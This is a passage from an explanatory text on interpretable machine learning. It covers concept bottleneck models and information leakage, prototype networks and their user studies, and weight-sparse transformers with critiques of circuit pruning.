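*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σ *L*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

The first term measures the error in the label, and the sum measures the errors in the concept scores. The constant λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. Koh and colleagues call this the joint model. In the sequential model, they train *g* on the concepts first and then train *f* on *g*'s scores. In the independent model, they train *f* on the true concept values, so *f* receives *g*'s scores only when the model is in use.

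They tested all three on two tasks. The first is to predict the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points and ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The second is to identify bird species in the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table compares the models with an unrestricted network trained without concepts.

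| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the restriction did not make predictions worse, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the unrestricted network. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds in testing. The unrestricted network then got the species wrong 63% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and any one of them is less useful to *g*.

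A person can read more of the bird model than of the X-ray model. For birds, *f* is a weighted sum, so one can look up how much a red wing counts towards each species. For X-rays, *f* is a small neural network, so a radiologist can read the ten scores but can't see how *f* turns them into a grade.

### Correcting a concept

A radiologist can, however, change a score and see how that affects the grade. Suppose the model grades a knee as severely arthritic and gives a high score for bone spurs, but she recognises the supposed spur as a flaw in the image. She corrects that score, and *f* recalculates the grade from the corrected score and the nine unchanged ones.

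Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the recorded concept values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting bird concepts also raised accuracy, though it took several groups of concepts to make a large difference. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, so the simulation assumes an expert who never misjudges a concept. For birds it also assumes that all members of a species have the same features, because the researchers had replaced the noisy labels for individual photographs with a majority vote for each species. They call the bird results optimistic for these reasons.

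The independent model gained the most from corrections, which makes sense because its *f* learned from true concept values, and corrections supply those values. But in a joint model for the X-rays with a very small λ, replacing the scores with the true values slightly raised the error. Its *f* must have been using something in the scores besides the concepts they were named after.

### What a score of 0.7 can carry

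Suppose a model has to tell ravens from crows using only the concept "wing is black". Both species have black wings, so the true value of the concept is 1 for every bird, and a model that used the true value couldn't tell them apart. But the concept network outputs a number between 0 and 1. If it gives ravens 0.7 and crows 0.6, perhaps because the score also reflects beak size, the second function can learn to label every bird that scores above 0.65 a raven, and it will be right every time.

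A person who reads "wing is black: 0.7" will take it as moderate confidence that the wing is black, but the model uses the score as a code for the species. *g* would still pass any test of concept accuracy, since 0.6 and 0.7 both round to "yes". If a birdwatcher looks at a photograph of a crow, sees the score of 0.6, confirms that the wing is black and changes the score to 1, the new score is above 0.65. This accurate correction makes the model change its answer from "crow" to "raven", which is wrong.

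This is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the scores *ĉ* give about the label once the yes-or-no concepts *c* are known:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that ID3 uses. If ravens and crows are equally common, knowing that the wing is black leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing the score leaves none, so one bit has leaked.

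Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by training knee X-ray models with a single concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the true value had a typical error of 0.80, so the concept by itself is a poor guide to the grade. The joint model using the same concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. It had evidently encoded most of its information about the knee in that one number. The independent model's error was 0.79, about what the concept alone would give.

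Margeloiu and colleagues also looked at which pixels affected each concept. Wing-pattern scores depended on the whole bird, and leg-colour scores did not depend on the leg. Independent models showed the same pattern, so leakage from joint training can't explain it. A more likely cause is the majority vote. If every bird of a species has the same recorded leg colour, a network can infer the colour from any feature that identifies the species. They caution that their saliency methods may not suit concept models, and Rudin's complaint about saliency maps also applies here.

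Separate training does not prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were both false for every remaining image. They froze that network and trained a second one to decide from its two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The second network should have done no better than 50%, but it was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the first network's boundary between fours and other digits, and odd and even digits tend to lie at different distances from that boundary. The scores therefore carried information about whether a digit was odd or even, although the first network was never trained on that distinction.

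Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label depended on three independent facts and the model had concepts for only two. Predictions based on the true values of those two could reach an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its scores for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third fact.

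### Attempts to stop leakage

Rounding the scores, so that *f* receives only yes or no, would stop the raven code. But *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with rounded scores start from much lower accuracy and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. Rounding also doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image.

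They also tried adding an unlabelled slot for whatever the concepts leave out. In principle, this should reduce the need for the named scores to carry extra information, but the missing fact did not reliably go into the slot, and facts that belonged elsewhere sometimes did. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated also failed, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, report better results with Monte-Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off. They claim that the resulting scores contain no leaked information.

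Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace part of the problem to an insufficient set of concepts. One response is to accept that the list will be incomplete and give *f* a second, unnamed channel from the image. Gao and colleagues still class these hybrids as intrinsically interpretable, but say that they give up some fidelity for performance. Koh and colleagues had pointed out the difficulty in 2020: if the side channel also carries information about the wing, changing the wing score no longer shows what the wing contributes. (The idea of a bottleneck has since spread to language models, including Steerling-8B, which produces its output through named concepts.)

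Recent work has focused on measuring leakage and training models to reduce it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) stresses that accurate concepts can still leak. For example, a model can encode the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for leakage to the training loss. The typical error in the concepts fell from 0.220 to 0.107, and leakage about the label fell from 0.208 to 0.145, so about 70% of the measured leakage remained.

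A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do, using one training run for each of four designs. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098. The higher score is expected because a list can carry more extra information. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Because its predictions do not depend on the concepts, the concepts leak almost nothing, but they also do not explain the predictions.

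*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a model can use leaked information harmlessly. If a bottleneck without leakage is too inaccurate to deploy, a leaky model that responds properly to corrections could be the better tool. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examine two conditions that were supposed to guarantee proper responses to corrections: the side channel should contain everything about the label that the concepts miss, and information about each named concept should stay in that concept's own score. They prove that a model can satisfy the second condition exactly and the first arbitrarily closely, while true corrections still make its predictions arbitrarily worse. The proof shows only that such cases exist, but in their experiments, harm from corrections was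 also associated with incomplete concept sets.

Verghese and colleagues add that a real user will correct only a few concepts, which can make the prediction worse even when correcting all of them would improve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds its scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing. The true values are 2 and 1, but the model predicts 1 and 2. The total of 3 is right because the errors cancel. If the radiologist corrects only the spurs, the total becomes 4. Verghese and colleagues therefore penalise a model during training whenever one more true correction increases its error. Combined with an older penalty on the error after all corrections, this made harmful corrections substantially less frequent and less severe, with little loss of accuracy. The method works without eliminating leakage, but a user still cannot take a score of 0.7 at face value.

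### Comparing patches with stored patches

Concept bottlenecks need somebody to list the concepts and label them. Rudin and her colleagues at Duke avoided this in the image networks she cites as evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, based on how people justify their classifications. A birdwatcher might say that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. Training ProtoPNet requires only the species label for each photograph.

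An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of between 128 and 512 numbers. The model also stores ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length. If *d* is the distance between the numbers for a patch and the numbers for a prototype, the similarity score is

similarity = max over patches of log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)]

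The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The model then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph scores 6.499 for the head of a red-bellied woodpecker and 4.392 for its wing, and both scores count towards that species.

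Training has three stages. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the network so that every training photograph has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the picture the user sees comes from the patch that the model compares against. In the last stage, the algorithm adjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and the wrong species towards zero, so that the model relies less often on what a bird does not resemble.

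Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and used photographs cropped to the bird to compare each version with the same network without prototypes.

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

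Adding prototypes raised accuracy for two of the networks and lowered it by up to 3.5 points for the others. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.4% reached by the best networks of the time on cropped photographs. The combined model keeps the same form, but a reader who wants to know why it chose a species has to look at about thirty comparisons.

### Similar to the network, or similar to people

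A similarity score is faithful in the narrow sense that the network computed it from that patch and that prototype, and a different score would change the result. But someone who sees two bird heads side by side will assume the network matched them because they look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in both directions.

They first looked for patches that the network rates as similar but people do not. They took correctly classified photographs and, to move a match somewhere absurd, changed some pixels by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. In their main example, the network then matched a stored bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photograph. In a test on 200 photographs, they moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of cases for one network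 and 93% for another. Training the networks to resist such changes cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

The second test matters more in practice, because nobody is likely to tamper with a birdwatcher's photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. People can barely see the difference. The networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the originals, where the scores for the matching prototypes dropped sharply. They had learned to use traces of compression to recognise species. The explanation would not have revealed this, because it still showed one bird's head next to another's. Compressing random training photographs from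 every species mostly fixed the problem, but a developer would first have to know about it.

A doctor could see the unwanted asthma pattern in the pneumonia model because it had its own labelled curve. ProtoPNet, by contrast, shows where it found a match, but the reasons for the match lie in its convolutional network, which is still opaque.

### A user study

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations help people judge a model's predictions. They recruited 950 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies, and left out species names so that nobody could rely on what they knew about birds. Besides ProtoPNet, they tested ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions; and GradCAM, a post hoc method that draws a heat map over the image.

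In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column below covers photographs the model classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species picked out of four |
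|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Wrong predictions were least convincing with ProtoPNet's explanations, but people picked the right species more often with GradCAM's heat maps than with either kind of prototype. Kim and colleagues had to adapt the task to each method, so small differences mean little.

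They also asked people to rate how similar each matched pair looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were negative in both tasks but not statistically significant, so the study found no evidence that people saw more similarity in the pairs the model scored higher. These photographs were unaltered, which suggests that the mismatch is not confined to Hoffmann and colleagues' altered images.

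Participants said they would switch from a model that explains its predictions to one that doesn't only if the second were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, and they wanted the larger gain for high-risk uses. ProtoPNet loses less accuracy than that. But the explanations participants valued often didn't help them notice the model's mistakes.

The participants were not birdwatchers, and the full explanations were too complicated for them. Participants who judged ProtoPNet did not see most of the numerical detail. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and those who judged it saw the model's earlier decisions for each photograph and made only the last two themselves. An ornithologist might notice that a wing bar in the photograph is the wrong shape. Kim and colleagues agree that a better test would use experts on a real task.

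### Mammograms

The best case for prototypes is probably a version for mammograms that Alina Barnett and others in Rudin's group published in 2021, which combines named concepts with stored examples. The network compares a suspicious mass with stored examples of how the edge of a mass can look, such as smooth or spiky, then estimates from the comparison whether the mass is malignant. Radiologists already describe masses in these terms. They also marked the relevant region on some of the training images, and the training loss penalised the network for finding matches elsewhere. The researchers found the network no less accurate at classifying edges than a black box trained on the same data. They intended it as an aid for a radiologist, who would be far better able than Kim and colleagues' participants to reject a bad comparison.

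The marked regions help prevent matches in the wrong place, which are a danger when the training set is small and healthy tissue may correlate with the diagnosis by chance. They do less to prevent matches in the right place for the wrong reason. If most of the spiky masses came from one scanner, the network could use that scanner's noise along the edge of the mass, and the comparison would still look sensible. Hoffmann and colleagues worry about medical images because flaws in an explanation are harder to spot in them than in pictures of birds.

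### Training on human judgements of similarity

If the network's idea of similarity differs from ours, one can try to train it on ours. A common method shows people three images and asks which is the odd one out. If the network's similarity for images *i* and *j* is *s*ᵢⱼ, one can model the chance that people keep *i* and *j* together as

e^*s*ᵢⱼ / (e^*s*ᵢⱼ + e^*s*ᵢₖ + e^*s*ⱼₖ)

For example, if the three pairs have similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the network predicts that people will keep the first pair together about 67% of the time. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit people's answers.

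Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this on a large scale in work published in 2025. They trained one network to imitate human answers, used it to generate similarity judgements for many more images, and fine-tuned other vision networks on those judgements. The fine-tuned networks matched human judgements more closely on a range of similarity tasks, and they also did better on several ordinary tests of image recognition.

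Such training addresses the gap that Kim and colleagues measured, because a short distance between two images would then be better evidence that a person would call them alike. However, the training would have to cover the kinds of comparison the classifier makes. A network that agrees with people about whole pictures of animals and furniture may still compare two wing bars differently than they would, and its agreement might not survive the kind of pixel changes that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The training also does not show which features the network uses, since two judges can agree on every pair they have seen while looking at different features.

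Matching human judgements of similarity too closely would also limit what a network can distinguish. Most people cannot tell some species of sparrow apart, and a network that matched their judgements exactly could not either. For mammograms, the judgements would have to come from radiologists, and a network that matched them perfectly would miss any sign of cancer that they overlook.

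## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks both rely on a large, unreadable network to turn pixels into scores. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and a person can trace them one by one. The researchers did not choose the models' concepts in advance. They hoped that with so few connections, training would produce neurons that each respond to one recognisable thing.

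### Few connections per neuron

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its layers update these lists, and the model uses the last token's final list to predict the next token. Each place in a list is called a channel. A neuron multiplies each channel by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the total and adds multiples of the output back to the channels. Attention moves information from the lists for earlier tokens into the lists for later ones.

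In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel, and most neurons respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A neuron with only a few connections cannot take part in much superposition.

After every training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It begins with all the weights and gradually lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The algorithm also lets only about a quarter of the neurons and channels in a layer be active at once.

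Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by other OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They left one part of each model dense, a table that predicts the next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to read because each entry concerns one pair of tokens, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Pruning a model to one task

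Even a sparse model has too many connections to read as a whole, so the researchers studied one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they then pruned the trained model, deleting parts of it to find the smallest part that could still do the task. This part, called a circuit, consists of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes a channel) and edges (the nonzero weights between nodes).

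Deleting a node here means freezing it at its average value over the training text, a method called mean ablation. The node can no longer carry information about the current input, but other nodes still receive a typical value from it. The pruning algorithm gives each node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

(task loss) + *c* × (number of nodes kept)

where the constant *c* sets the price of a node. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. For each combination of model and task, the researchers ran the algorithm 256 times to find good settings.

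The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, by design. Freezing only the circuit severely reduced performance, which suggests the model had no other complete mechanism for the task.

### How one model closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind of mark. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

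In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two kinds.

The second step is attention, in a later layer. Each earlier token *j* has a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ, and the current token has a query *q*. The current token receives

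Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *w*ⱼ = e^(*qk*ⱼ) / Σ e^(*qk*ᵢ)

The attention head outputs an average of the tokens' values, weighted towards tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit the detector neuron supplies the key, the neuron for the kind of mark supplies the value, and the query is nearly constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 6 and ten other tokens have keys of 0. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or about 0.98. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and the other tokens' values are 0, the current token receives +0.98 or −0.98 and the model predicts the same kind of mark.

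A person can do this sum by hand, so the circuit is simulatable even though the whole model is not. The circuit also works much as a programmer would, by looking back for the opening mark and copying it. Gao and colleagues tested the claim about the query on the whole training distribution, not just this task. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it did. Only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the training text.

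### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to decide whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. A programmer would count the open brackets. The model has an attention channel that detects open brackets, but a second step averages this signal over all the tokens so far instead of adding it up. A later attention head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

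Averaging open brackets can cause errors that counting them would not. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give 0.01, so a model that uses the average should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested the unpruned model, and it did predict a single bracket for long nested lists. They also made it treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made the error on long nested lists.

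The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes they had not yet seen, which is a good test of an explanation. The circuit's reasoning is also mildly foreign. Each step is easy to follow, but few people would think to judge how deeply a list is nested from the average number of brackets per token.

The third circuit that the researchers worked through by hand tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name onto the token where the program defines the variable. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type from there. The table shows how many edges connect each circuit's main parts to the rest of the model.

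| Task | Main parts | Edges to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, so someone could plausibly find it just by following connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could find the other two without examples of the task. Each of the three circuits took about a day's work, and the researchers had chosen these tasks because the circuits looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes the explanations of harder behaviours as partial but still useful for predicting what the model will do.

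### Capability, size and cost

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicts ordinary code, and interpretability by the average number of edges in its circuits. At a fixed total model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more possible positions for the same number of connections, so each neuron needs fewer. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

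So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. Beyond that, the researchers found it hard to keep the models interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still lists this problem as unsolved.

A readable model lost no noticeable accuracy on the pneumonia data, but a sparse language model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered among thousands of zeros don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply solid blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap between sparse and dense models, but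 Gao and colleagues argue that even chips designed for sparse models could not close it.

The paper's first author, leogao (2025), says in a forum post of the same title that the method will probably never be used to train frontier models directly. The aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. In a comment, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale. He presumed that the circuits for a model's high-level goals, which an overseer would most want to read, involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

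### Bridges and cheaper routes

If frontier models have to be dense, a sparse model might still help to explain one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model and connected the two by bridges. A bridge is a pair of maps between the models' internal values at the same depth. One map, *f*, turns the dense model's values *h*ᵈ into the sparse model's values *h*ˢ, and the other, *g*, goes back. Part of the training loss is the translation error at every bridge:

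Σ [error(*f*(*h*ᵈ), *h*ˢ) + error(*g*(*h*ˢ), *h*ᵈ)]

Another part of the loss comes from mixed runs, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other runs the remaining layers. This part penalises any difference between the mixed run's predictions and the dense model's.

The researchers tried this with a four-layer dense model. In one bridged sparse model, they found a channel that encoded the kind of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, changed the sparse model's channel to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A second edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect in the intended direction.

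These two edits are promising, but a bridged sparse model is a post hoc explanation of the dense one, so Rudin's objection applies to it. A successful edit also doesn't show that the two models reach their answers by the same steps.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a weight matrix *W* from a finished dense model and find two sparse matrices whose product *AB* is close to *W*. This avoids training a second model from scratch. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. They did this for all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and then adjusted the remaining nonzero values. The result had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they had trained to be sparse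 from the start. It needed 20.6 million tokens of text instead of 2.9 billion.

That is a large saving, but both models were only about 68% sparse, so their units have many more connections than those in OpenAI's sparsest models. The resulting model is also an approximation, so using it to explain the original GPT-2 has the same problem as using a bridge. But someone who runs the approximation in place of the original can read the weights that produce the output.

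A model can also have many weights but few active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. They had a language model describe what a neuron responds to, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for chance.

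Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 such models and fitted their losses with

loss = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

where *M* is the width of the neuron layers, as a multiple of the number of channels, and *K* is the number of active neurons. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. This looks far cheaper than removing weights, but the formula comes from very small models and simple text. Each neuron also keeps all its connections, so the wiring remains much harder to trace.

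### Circuits that the full model does not use

Pruning shows that a small circuit can do a task, but not that the full model does it that way. In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments with new models, trained on simple English stories, and found evidence that a pruned circuit can do a task differently from the full model.

The main finding mostly held up. In two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The other was to predict the next word in sentences with two people, such as "him" after "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". In the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less marked. The circuits also looked interpretable.

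The researcher then invented a nonsense version of the first task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model had learned this from the stories, but pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. By deleting nodes, the algorithm had in effect built a mechanism for a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

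Circuits for the real tasks could be misleading too. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token back to the name. In the pruned model it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except on names. Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one, so someone reading the circuit would have mislabelled it.

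The last experiment tested how circuits generalise. The researcher pruned one model for the two-person task 100 times from different random starting points, using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite sexes. A circuit can get these right by matching the pronoun to the first name, as it should, or by choosing the pronoun for the sex opposite to the second person's. For "when Mia was at the store, Rita urged", the first method gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model was right on 89% of opposite-sex sentences and 81% of same-sex ones, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Of the 100 circuits, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-sex sentences.

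Part of the problem may be that transformers rescale each token's list of numbers to a standard size before predicting the next token. Suppose 40 nodes in the full model each push slightly towards the right answer, and the list also contains much larger values unrelated to that answer. A circuit with only two of these nodes pushes a twentieth as hard, but pruning has also removed most of the unrelated values, so the rescaling magnifies the push that remains. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. Circuits from a larger model then generalised better, but those from a smaller model generalised worse.

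Usual measures of a circuit's quality would miss these faults. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit's faithfulness as

(score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

This measure equals 1 whenever the circuit scores as well as the full model, even if the circuit computes its answers differently. A better test would delete subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen at random or to make the circuit fail, instead of deleting all of them at once. If a circuit works only because two important nodes outside it cancel out when both are deleted, deleting just one of them should expose this.

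*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) reports a similar change of role in GPT-2 after pruning meant to make the model smaller. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that together work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Faumi left all 26 in place and removed 30% of the model's neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. Heads that had made the right name more likely now made it less likely, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time.

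The replication also has limits. Its author concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The experiments set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values because this usually gave smaller circuits. The author later thought that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's circuits used averages, and the replication did not test those circuits.

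Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires that replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on other text, not just the average, leaves the result unchanged. The bracket circuit is the best supported of the three because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. We can't assume this would be true of a circuit that has passed only the pruning test. When Yan and colleagues extracted circuits from their own sparse-trained model, removing the circuit barely hurt performance, or even improved it, on two of four tasks. Their model was much less sparse than OpenAI's, and they picked nodes by a simpler method than learned switches, so the extraction may be at fault here too.

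### Reading one weight at a time

Researchers can test sparse training without pruning the model down to a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person can understand a single weight across all the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one rule says that a weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

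To test a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applies and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (*L*_rule − *L*_full) / (*L*_zero − *L*_full)

Here *L*_full is the loss of the intact model, *L*_zero is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and *L*_rule is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.00004, the recovery is 90%. A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it where its rule applies gives a recovery of at least 75%, restoring it everywhere else gives at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of all tokens. The rule also has to work on text that the language model did not see when writing the rule.

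Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small public dense model. The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse models and 5% to 9% in the dense ones. (The later paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for interpretable weights.) When the researchers repeated the measurement on ten separate samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably, the share fell to nearly zero in the dense models but remained substantial in the sparse ones.

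The method can also break a neuron's meaning into parts. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter mainly for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Because the researchers tested each weight in the full model on a broad sample of text, these results avoid the main fault that the replication found in pruning. They are the best evidence so far that sparse training itself makes a model easier to interpret.

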